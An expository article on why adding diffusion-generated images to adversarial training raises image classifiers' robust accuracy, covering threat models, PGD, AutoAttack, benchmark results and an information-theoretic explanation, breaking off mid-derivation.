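# Why diffusion-generated images improve adversarial robustness without adding new information

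## Adversarial training and how generated images are added to it

An image classifier is a neural network that scores a picture for each class on a fixed list and picks the class with the highest score. Alterations to the picture too slight for a person to notice can change that answer, and adversarial training is the most widely used way to make a classifier resist them. Since 2021, researchers have improved adversarial training by adding images from a diffusion model, the kind of image generator that many text-to-image systems use. The gains are large, even though the diffusion model in the standard experiment was trained only on the classifier's own training images.

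Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers.

### Adversarial examples and the threat model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that a classifier gets it wrong. "Small" needs a definition, and the threat model supplies it: it is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it as the set of all valid images $z$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original image $x$:

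$$\{\, z \in [0,1]^d \;:\; \|z - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. An image $z$ from this set is adversarial if the classifier classifies $x$ correctly but assigns $z$ a different class.

The usual choice is $p = \infty$ with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each by at most 8 steps up or down, about 3% of the range. Rotating the picture or pasting a sticker onto it falls outside this threat model, and a classifier that is robust to small changes in the values may still fail against such changes.

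The same papers often report results for a second threat model, which limits the Euclidean length ($\ell_2$ norm) of the whole perturbation to 128/255, or about 0.5. A perturbation of that length spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by a little over 2 steps, but the attacker may also concentrate it on a few pixels and change those a great deal.

### One attack, step by step

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It assumes an attacker who knows the network's weights and can therefore compute, for every value in the image, whether raising it would increase the loss. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so a high loss means a bad answer. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, write one step of the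 attack as

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_S\!\left(\delta^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta^{(k)};\theta),\,y\big)\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $S$ the set of allowed perturbations, $f$ the network with weights $\theta$, $y$ the correct label and $\eta$ the step size. The attack starts from a random perturbation inside $S$. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, throws away everything except the signs, and moves each value by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss. Any value that has left the allowed band goes back to the edge of the band.

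*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang et al., 2023) uses ten such steps of 2/255 each for training on CIFAR-10. For example, suppose the random start moves a colour value from 100 to 105. If the gradient is positive, the first step moves the value to 107. A second positive gradient would move it to 109, but it stops at 108, the edge of the band. If the gradient's sign then flips because the other 3,071 values have changed, the next step moves it down to 106. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20, which is enough to cross the full band of 16.

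### Adversarial training and its objective

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation of a given image that produces the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses the weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. In practice the two alternate. The training procedure attacks a batch of images with PGD, updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels, and attacks the next batch afresh, because perturbations found for the old weights no longer fit the new ones. Rebuffi and colleagues estimate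 that, with ten attack steps, this takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

If PGD found the exact inner maximum, a loss close to zero would guarantee that no allowed perturbation fools the network on those images. PGD only finds local maxima, so the guarantee doesn't strictly hold. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse perturbations, though isolated ones could still exist.

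The objective also contains an expectation over $\mathcal{D}$, the true distribution of images and labels. Because $\mathcal{D}$ is unknown, training replaces this expectation with an average over the 50,000 training images. Adding generated images changes only the set of images in this average.

Most of the work on generated images uses TRADES, a variant of the adversarial training loss that sums two terms. The first is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unperturbed image. The second is $\beta$ times the largest divergence between the network's predictions on the clean and perturbed images that an allowed perturbation can cause. This second term penalises any change in the prediction, even if the original prediction was wrong. The weight $\beta$ (5 in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs) sets how much clean accuracy to trade for robustness.

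In adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test images falls after a certain point, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Ordinary training mostly doesn't have this problem. Rice, Wong and Kolter described it in 2020 and named it robust overfitting. Their remedy was early stopping, which means tracking robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeping the version of the network that did best on them.

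### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the strongest attack found within the threat model. Images it gets wrong without an attack also count as failures, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. The measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, since a better attack could lower it but not raise it.

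Early claims about robustness were unreliable. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They attribute many of the inflated figures to the PGD attack's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. When a network is so confident that the probability of the correct class rounds to 1, the gradient rounds to 0 and the attack has no direction to move in. In one of their examples, dividing all the network's scores by a constant made the same attack work again, even though this doesn't change any of the network's predictions.

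Their replacement, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune:

- a version of PGD that adapts its own step size, run on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same attack on a loss that rescaling the scores doesn't affect, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn (on CIFAR-10, all of them);
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again aimed at nine classes;
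- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Some of the papers on generated images use a similar test, which runs the adaptive PGD attacks followed by another multi-target attack. The choice of test hardly matters for CIFAR-10. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) ran both on seven models, and the two figures never differed by more than 0.13 percentage points.

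RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. By late 2022 it covered more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which is lower if someone has found a stronger attack. Researchers usually compare entries that used extra real images separately from those that used only the original training set. Classifiers trained with generated images belong to the second group if the generator was also trained only on that set.

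### How a diffusion model draws an image

A diffusion model starts from a process that destroys images. In the model known as DDPM (2020), each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little random noise. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, give the step as follows, with $a_t$ for the share of the signal that survives step $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

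After enough steps, nothing of the picture remains. To train the model, we take a training image, add the amount of noise for a randomly chosen step $t$, and have a neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ predict that noise from the noisy image. The loss is the squared error of the prediction. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so the network's best prediction is an average over them, weighted by how likely each is. To predict well, the network has to learn what images of this kind tend to look like.

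Drawing a new image runs the process backwards. The starting point is pure noise, and each step removes part of the noise that the network predicts and adds back a small amount of fresh noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{a_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-a_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar a_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z_t$$

Here $\bar a_t$ is the product of all the $a$ values up to step $t$, $z_t$ is the fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ is its size. The early steps set the rough layout and colours, and the later ones fill in detail. Different starting noise gives a different image, so the number of possible images is practically unlimited. EDM, a diffusion model from 2022, needs only about 20 steps per image. Some diffusion models are class-conditional, which means the network also receives a class label during training, so that a user can later request an image of a particular class, such as a frog.

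The usual score for a generator is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute it, one passes a set of generated images and a set of real ones through a trained image network called Inception, takes the network's internal features, and summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of those features. The FID is the distance between the two summaries:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

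A lower FID means that the generated images are statistically closer to the real ones. Gowal and colleagues report an FID of 3.15 for DDPM on CIFAR-10, and 117.62 for a crude baseline that fits one Gaussian distribution to the images of each class and produces coloured blurs. They also note that FID doesn't penalise copying, so a generator that reproduced its training images would get an almost perfect score.

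### The recipe

The standard recipe, as Gowal and colleagues describe it, has three stages. The first is to train two models on the same 50,000 images: a generator and a classifier with no adversarial training. The classifier is used only to supply labels, and it doesn't have to be robust because nobody attacks the images it labels.

The second stage is to draw images and label them. Gowal and colleagues used a DDPM that takes no class labels, so each image needed a pseudo-label, meaning the class that the ordinary classifier assigned to it. They drew images until they had 100,000 for each class, a million in all. The classifier labelled 95.68% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its accuracy on the generated images is harder to measure because they have no true labels. A wrong pseudo-label is harmful because it trains the robust classifier to predict the wrong class, even when the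 image is perturbed. Carmon and colleagues introduced this labelling method in 2019 for real photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, and Rebuffi and colleagues later applied it to generated images.

Wang and colleagues mostly avoid pseudo-labels. Their EDM is class-conditional, so they label each image with the class they asked the model to generate. They still use an ordinary classifier to filter images for a set of one million. They generate five million, score them all, and keep the highest-scoring fifth of each class. For larger sets, they keep every image they generate.

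The third stage is to train the robust classifier on a mixture of the two sources. Gowal and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \;\; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}\!\left[\max_{\delta\in S} \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\right] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\!\left[\max_{\delta\in S} \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,f_{\mathrm{NR}}(x)\big)\right]$$

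where $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ is the generator's distribution, $f_{\mathrm{NR}}(x)$ is the pseudo-label from the ordinary, non-robust classifier, and $\alpha$ is the real share. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives back plain adversarial training, and $\alpha = 0$ uses generated images only. Both terms contain the inner maximisation, so the generated images come under attack during training exactly as the real ones do. The actual runs use the TRADES loss in place of the plain cross-entropy, and draw the generated images once, in advance.

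The papers call $\alpha$ the "original-to-generated ratio", which is slightly misleading because $\alpha$ is the fraction of real images in the whole batch. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that a ratio of 0.3 means three real images for every seven generated ones.

Wang and colleagues' basic setting uses a WRN-28-10 classifier, a medium-sized wide residual network with 36 million weights. The batch size is 512 and the real share is 0.3, so each batch holds about 154 real images with their original labels and about 358 generated images with theirs. Every image gets a small random shift and sometimes a mirror flip. Ten PGD steps, starting from a fresh random perturbation, then produce a perturbed version of each image. The TRADES loss, averaged over the batch, gives one gradient and one update of the weights. Each image counts equally in that average, so the mix of real and generated images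 in the batch implements the factor $\alpha$. After each update, the procedure also updates a running average of the weights, keeping 99.5% of the old average and adding 0.5% of the new weights, and the network with these averaged weights is the one tested.

An epoch still means 50,000 images, now 15,000 real and 35,000 generated, so adding generated images doesn't increase the compute for a run of the same length. Over 400 epochs, plain adversarial training uses each real image about 400 times. With a real share of 0.3 and a million generated images, each real image appears about 120 times and each generated one about 14 times, so a real image is still used between eight and nine times as often as a generated one. If the two sets were pooled and sampled at random, real images would make up less than 5% of each batch.

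The second stage can use any generator, but some generators produce much more useful images than others. In some published experiments, the generator is also trained on data from outside the classifier's original training set. For TinyImageNet, a set of 200 classes taken from the much larger ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on all of ImageNet. That model had access to photographs that the classifier's training set lacks, so the result doesn't show, as the CIFAR-10 results do, that generated images can help without adding new information. Wang and colleagues ran TinyImageNet experiments both with a generator trained on all of ImageNet and with one trained only on TinyImageNet.

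### Purification

Adversarial purification also uses a diffusion model and is easy to confuse with the recipe above. In purification, the diffusion model runs at test time. It adds noise to the incoming image, which an attacker may have altered, then removes the noise and passes the result to a classifier that may have had no adversarial training. When the diffusion model supplies training data instead, it generates the images before the robust classifier's training begins, and the trained classifier handles each image directly. According to Wang and colleagues, purification requires at least tens of times more computation per classification.

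Purification is also much harder to evaluate, because the purifier's random noise interferes with gradient-based attacks. Yuezhang and Wei compare evaluations of DiffPure, the best-known purification method, on CIFAR-10. The original evaluation, with AutoAttack, gave a robust accuracy of 70.64%. Two later groups used attacks better suited to random defences and measured 46.84% and 45.83%. A third group controlled for the randomness and measured 16.8%.

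## How much generated images raise robust accuracy

### The CIFAR-10 record

In 2020, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier trained only on the original 50,000 images was a WRN-70-16, a wide residual network with 267 million weights. Its robust accuracy was 57.14%. The same researchers also trained the network with extra photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images and reached 65.87%. The gap of almost 9 points fitted the common view that robust training needs far more data than ordinary training. But the result was awkward to build on, because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the collection over offensive content.

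In 2021, Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with a million DDPM images and no outside photographs, and it reached 63.58% robust accuracy. With 100 million images and 2,000 epochs of training, it reached 66.10%, slightly above the record set with outside photographs. Two years later, Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with EDM, kept the same network, and reached 70.69% with 50 million images. Their classifier was the first to pass 70% robust accuracy and 90% clean accuracy without outside data.

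Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) made the next large gain in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a deeper network, WRN-94-16, on 500 million samples and reached 73.71% robust accuracy. The samples included repeats, since there were only 300 million distinct generated images.

In April 2026 that model still ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, and another model from the same paper ranked third. MeanSparse, in second place, takes the trained WRN-94-16 and adds an operator that suppresses small variations in its internal features, so all three entries depend on generated images. MeanSparse's robust accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack but falls to 73.10% under an attack adapted to the operator, which is lower than the original WRN-94-16's.

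In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher robust accuracy, 74.97%, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They used a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another through attention, and the 50 million EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released. This result would rank first on RobustBench, but the model isn't among the top three there, so the figure relies on the paper's own evaluation.

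Progress without generated images has been much slower. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares recent training methods on CIFAR-10, and the best robust accuracy without generated images is 57.71%. That is about the same as the 2020 record, although the network is smaller (a WRN-34-10). Training this classifier still involved a diffusion model, because it pulled the classifier's internal features towards those of an EDM.

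### Separating the images from the network and the training time

Only part of the improvement in record accuracy comes from the generated images. The 57.14% model trained for 200 epochs and the 70.69% model for 2,000, and the later records also used different networks. Comparing two classifiers with the same architecture and a similar amount of training gives a better measure of the images' effect.

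The cleanest comparison comes from Gowal and colleagues, who trained ten WRN-28-10 classifiers on the original images alone and got an average robust accuracy of 54.44%, with a standard deviation of 0.39 points. The same network, trained for the same 400 epochs with a million DDPM images added, reached 60.73%. The gain of 6.29 points is about 16 times the standard deviation between runs. The 60.73% figure is slightly inflated because it comes from the better of two runs, chosen on held-out images, but two such runs differ by only about 0.12 points on average.

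A million DDPM images raise the WRN-70-16's robust accuracy by 6.44 points. Without generated images, moving from the WRN-28-10 to the WRN-70-16, which has about seven times as many weights, adds only 2.70 points, less than half as much.

Another group, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), found similar gains at about the same time. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, they raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-10 from 53.1% to 60.6% and that of a much smaller ResNet-18 from 48.7% to 55.7%. With the generated images, the ResNet-18 beat a published WRN-34-20 that has 16 times as many weights. Their comparison is less strict because they add generated images to each batch on top of the real ones. This doubles the training time relative to the baseline, so some of the gain could come from the extra computation.

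Wang and colleagues avoid this because their generated images replace real ones in the batch and an epoch stays at 50,000 images. With a batch size of 512, an epoch has about 98 weight updates, whether the generated set holds one million or 50 million images. A WRN-28-10 trained this way for 400 epochs with a million EDM images reached 63.35% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.12 over five runs. This is almost 9 points above Gowal and colleagues' baseline for the same network and number of epochs, though the two groups' settings differ in details such as batch size.

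The rule fixes the time per epoch but not the number of epochs, and the best results use many more epochs. With a WRN-70-16, Wang and colleagues reached 65.54% robust accuracy using one million images and 400 epochs, and 70.69% using 50 million images and 2,000 epochs. The shorter run achieved 8.40 of the 13.55 points between the 2020 baseline and their record. The other 5.15 points came from more images and longer training together.

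Some of the progress since 2023 came from larger networks and longer training, without new images. Wu and colleagues used the same 50 million images throughout. Their smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, reached 71.31% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs and 72.52% after 6,000. The larger ViT-L/2 reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation as Wang and colleagues had for their record, but trained a network less than a third of the size on more images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, almost one percentage point higher.

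At a fixed network size and a modest training length, generated images add roughly 6 to 9 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The rest of the rise from 57% to about 74% came from larger runs. Computation alone does not explain those remaining points, because robust overfitting limits how much a classifier can gain from long training on the original images.

Wu and colleagues found a much larger gain in one experiment, almost 17 points, probably because their network and training schedule were poorly suited to a small dataset. They trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of original and generated images, and measured robust accuracy with a 40-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack and takes less compute. Robust accuracy was 56.85% with original images only and 73.77% with 90% generated images. They didn't use early stopping, so the first figure probably includes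 a large loss from robust overfitting that a standard baseline would have avoided. Transformers also tend to need more data than residual networks.

Classifiers can even train without the original photographs. One of Bartoldson and colleagues' networks trained only on generated images and reached 71.7% robust accuracy, a point above the previous record.

### Generated images against outside photographs

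In 2021, generated images and outside photographs gave similar robust accuracy. With a WRN-28-10, a million DDPM images gave 60.73%, against 60.04% for the best RobustBench entry that used outside photographs. With the larger WRN-70-16, a million DDPM images gave only 63.58%, and it took 100 million images and a longer training run to pass the 65.87% from outside photographs. Clean accuracy was still higher with the photographs, at 91.10% against 88.74%.

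These comparisons don't hold the number of images constant. The outside set that Sehwag and colleagues compare against has 500,000 photographs, selected from a much larger collection. Per image, real photographs probably helped more than DDPM images, but a generator can supply as many images as the training can use.

Better generators have since removed the remaining advantage of published models that used photographs. When Wang and colleagues published their results, the best existing model with outside data had 66.58% robust and 92.23% clean accuracy, while theirs reached 70.69% and 93.25%. The margin in robust accuracy was wider on CIFAR-100, at 42.67% against 36.88%. That dataset has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but spreads them over 100 classes. These results don't show that generated images would beat an equally large collection of new photographs, because nobody has 50 million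 labelled photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes for the comparison.

### Other datasets

The gain varies widely between datasets. Each row of the table below compares two classifiers with the same architecture. Attacks can change each colour value by up to 4/255 in the ImageNet rows and up to 8/255 in the others.

| Dataset | Network | Generated images | Robust accuracy without | Robust accuracy with | Gain in points | Source |
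|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 54.44% | 60.73% | 6.29 | Gowal and colleagues |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 56.83% | 60.90% | 4.07 | Gowal and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 30.03% | 33.49% | 3.46 | Gowal and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5 million | 44.44% | 45.30% | 0.86 | Gowal and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 5 million | 42.57% | 42.75% | 0.18 | Gowal and colleagues |
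| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | 4 million | 49.40% | 54.34% | 4.94 | Huang and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16, pretrained | 4 million | 51.62% | 54.88% | 3.26 | Huang and colleagues |

On SVHN, a dataset of small photographs of house-number digits, generated images raised robust accuracy by about 4 points. The gain grew with the better generator, and Wang and colleagues reached 64.01% with 50 million EDM images.

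Robust accuracy rose even more on CIFAR-100. A WRN-70-16 went from 30.03% without generated images to 38.69% with a million EDM images, a gain of 8.66 points, compared with 3.46 from DDPM images. Labels may explain part of this difference. Gowal and colleagues labelled their CIFAR-100 images with an ordinary classifier that was only 79.98% accurate on the test set, so many of the pseudo-labels were probably wrong. Wang and colleagues' class-conditional generator avoids this problem. Their 2023 result of 42.67% still ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list in April 2026, although Wu and colleagues report 44.07%.

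The gains in 2021 were weakest on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The ResNet-152 gained 2.27 points (40.04% to 42.31%) after 100 epochs of training, but only 0.86 points after 200. The smaller ResNet-50 gained almost nothing. Gowal and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory that a network needs spare capacity to benefit from imperfect images. Sehwag and colleagues also found very little gain on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, where generated images raised robust accuracy from 28.1% to 28.4% at a limit of 2/255.

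At least two things could explain the small effect. First, ImageNet already has many more photographs than CIFAR-10, so 5 million generated images enlarge it only about fourfold, while 1 million enlarge CIFAR-10 twentyfold. Second, ImageNet is harder to model, and the generators of 2021 were weaker than later ones.

Generated images can probably raise robust accuracy substantially even when the dataset is large. In newer work, Huang and colleagues generated 4 million images with LightningDiT, a recent diffusion model, and found gains of 3 to 5 points. Both classifiers started from DINOv3, a set of pretrained networks, before adversarial training on ImageNet. The classifiers trained without generated images had the same starting point, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But these networks already had good visual features, and the gains may be different for a network trained from scratch.

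The gain also didn't carry over to every kind of attack. Huang and colleagues tested the same ImageNet classifiers against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 2, which the training hadn't covered. Generated images raised the ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy from 40.01% to 43.54% but lowered the ViT-B/16's from 53.26% to 50.75%.

### Certified robustness

All the robust accuracies above are upper bounds, and generated images could inflate them by interfering with the attack, as some early defences did. Gowal and colleagues checked for this by examining each stage of AutoAttack. On their model with 66.10% robust accuracy, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, found no adversarial examples that the gradient-based attacks had missed. It would probably have found some if the model's gradients had been masked.

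Sehwag and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they also measured certified accuracy, which doesn't depend on any attack. They used randomized smoothing, which adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, has the network classify each copy, and takes the most common answer. If that answer is far enough ahead of the others, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation up to a certain Euclidean length can change it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the answer is correct and the guarantee covers perturbations of the required length. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, up to a small chance of error from sampling the noise.

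The guarantee had to cover perturbations up to a Euclidean length of about 111/255. This includes every perturbation that changes each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 2/255, since its length is at most $\sqrt{3072}\times 2/255$. On CIFAR-10, the baseline with no additional images had a certified accuracy of 58.6%. Adding 500,000 outside photographs raised it to 63.8%, and a WRN-28-10 trained with 10 million generated images and no outside photographs reached 66.2%. A smaller network, ResNet-18, reached 64.6% with generated images.

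A weak attack can't have produced this 7.6-point gain. But the certified limit of 2/255 is a quarter of the usual 8/255, so the result doesn't confirm the size of the gain in the standard threat model.

The training also differed from adversarial training in that it never searched for a worst-case perturbation. Its loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image plus a penalty for changing the prediction when random noise is added. Generated images still helped, so at least part of their benefit must come from something other than their interaction with the attacks used in adversarial training.

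## What "no new information" rules out and what it does not

On CIFAR-10, the generator and the classifier learn from the same 50,000 images, yet generated images raise the classifier's robust accuracy by roughly 6 to 9 points. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, rules out the explanation that the generated images contain information about the world that the original images lack. It does not limit how much a particular network can improve at learning from the information it already has.

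### The data processing inequality

Nobody knows the true distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of images and labels, so we can treat it as a random quantity about which the training set $S$ gives evidence. Training on $S$ produces the generator, sampling from the generator produces the generated images $\hat S$, and training on both sets produces the classifier $f$:

$$\mathcal{D} \to S \to (S, \hat S) \to f$$

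The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The data processing inequality applies to chains like this one, where each link depends on the earlier ones only through the link just before it. In such a chain, mutual information with the first link can't increase from one link to the next.

To see why the generated images add nothing, we can split the information in the combined set into two parts:

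$$I(\mathcal{D};\, S, \hat S) = I(\mathcal{D};\, S) + I(\mathcal{D};\, \hat S \mid S)$$

The last term is the information about $\mathcal{D}$ that $\hat S$ adds beyond what $S$ provides. It is zero because, given $S$, the generated images depend only on random numbers, such as the generator's starting weights and the noise from which it draws each image. Pseudo-labels don't change this, since the ordinary classifier that supplies them also learned from $S$. So $I(\mathcal{D}; f) \le I(\mathcal{D}; S)$, no matter how many images the generated set holds.

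If no training photograph shows a frog from below, for example, the generator can only guess at that view, so its images provide no evidence about it. An ideal learner would also gain nothing from generated images. It would use $S$ to work out how probable each possible distribution is, then choose the classifier with the best expected robust accuracy. Adding $\hat S$ would not change those probabilities.

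The argument treats the generator's design as fixed in advance. But researchers developed these networks over years of work on many image collections, so the design reflects some knowledge of what photographs look like. That knowledge isn't in the 50,000 images, and the inequality doesn't stop it from reaching the classifier.

### Information that a limited learner can use

A real classifier is far from an ideal learner, because it has a fixed architecture and gradient descent finds its weights. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information in a way that accounts for such limits. In one of its examples, an encrypted message in theory carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but the plain text is much more useful to any realistic reader.

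Their definition starts from a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer is able to use:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

The first quantity is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve when predicting $Y$ from $X$. The second, usable information, is how much lower that loss is than the loss of the best predictor in the family that receives no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality holds. For smaller families, computation can increase usable information.

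Suppose $X$ is a pair of independent signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the label is whether they agree. The pair determines the label, so the mutual information between them is one bit. But under log loss, no linear classifier can use the pair to do better than guessing, so the usable information for linear classifiers is zero. If we replace the pair with its product, a linear classifier can predict the label perfectly, and the usable information rises to one bit.

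Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, says there is no violation because the transformation only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is about wording, since a transformation can increase usable information but never mutual information.

Usable information doesn't fit adversarial training exactly, because it measures what a predictor can get from its input, and generated images change the training set, not the test images. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure that fits better, epiplexity, which is what an observer with limited computation can learn from data. The paper lists the claim that deterministic transformations can't increase information as one of three apparent paradoxes of information theory. Generated images could help under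 either measure, but neither predicts whether the gain will be 1 point or 6.

### An example with eight points

A one-dimensional example shows how samples from a fitted model can improve a classifier. Suppose two classes follow Gaussian distributions with variance 1, the negatives centered at −1.5 and the positives at 1.5. The best boundary between them is 0. We don't know this, and have only four examples of each class:

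- negatives at −2, −1.5, −1 and 0.5;
- positives at 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5.

A nearest-neighbor rule gives each new point the label of the closest training point, so its boundary lies halfway between 0.5 and 1, at 0.75. The negative at 0.5 is two standard deviations above its class mean, and this one unlucky draw moves the boundary well to the right.

We fit a generator to the same eight points, using one Gaussian per class with a shared variance. The fitted means are −1 and 1.75. We then draw unlimited samples and label each with the class whose fitted Gaussian is higher at that point, which serves as its pseudo-label. The label changes at 0.375, the midpoint of the means, so a nearest-neighbor rule trained on these samples has its boundary there.

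The table shows each boundary's accuracy on the true distribution, first without an attack and then with an attacker who can move every point by up to 0.5.

| Boundary | Position | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor, eight points | 0.75 | 88.1% | 77.9% |
| Nearest neighbor, generated samples | 0.375 | 92.0% | 82.5% |
| Best possible | 0 | 93.3% | 84.1% |

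The generated samples contain no evidence beyond the eight points, but they add the assumption that each class forms a single symmetric bump and that both bumps have the same width. Under this assumption, the stray negative only shifts a mean of four values, whereas before it set the boundary by itself. A statistician who made the same assumption could compute 0.375 directly, without drawing samples. The nearest-neighbor rule cannot use the assumption directly, so the samples are a way to build it in.

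The result depends on how good the assumption is. If we estimate a separate variance for each class, the boundary between the two means is about 0.6, and more than a third of the improvement is lost. A wrong assumption can be worse than using no generator. Suppose a quarter of the positives belong to a second cluster around 10, and our sample has a positive at 10 instead of the one at 2.5. The best boundary near the negatives is then about 0.1, and the nearest-neighbor boundary is still 0.75. But the fitted mean of the positives rises to 3.625, which moves the generated boundary to about 1.31 and misclassifies the training point at 1.

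### The best possible diffusion model would copy its training set

A diffusion model doesn't assume that classes are Gaussian, and what it does assume is less obvious. Its assumptions can't come from its training loss, because a model that minimized that loss exactly would only reproduce its training images.

The derivation is short. Take a training image $x$, add Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to get a noisy image $y$, and ask a denoiser $m_\sigma$ to recover $x$ with the smallest squared error. (Predicting the noise, as in the description of DDPM above, is equivalent, since subtracting the noise from $y$ gives $x$.) With $N$ training images, $y$ could have come from any of them. The value that minimizes an average squared error is the mean, so the best output is an average of the training images, weighted by how likely each is to have produced $y$:

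$$m_\sigma(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\|y - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\left(-\|y - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}$$

As the noise shrinks, almost all the weight goes to the nearest training image. For example, suppose the only two training "images" are the numbers 0 and 1, and the noisy value is 0.6. At $\sigma = 1$, the weights are nearly equal and the output is 0.525. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the output is 0.99995.

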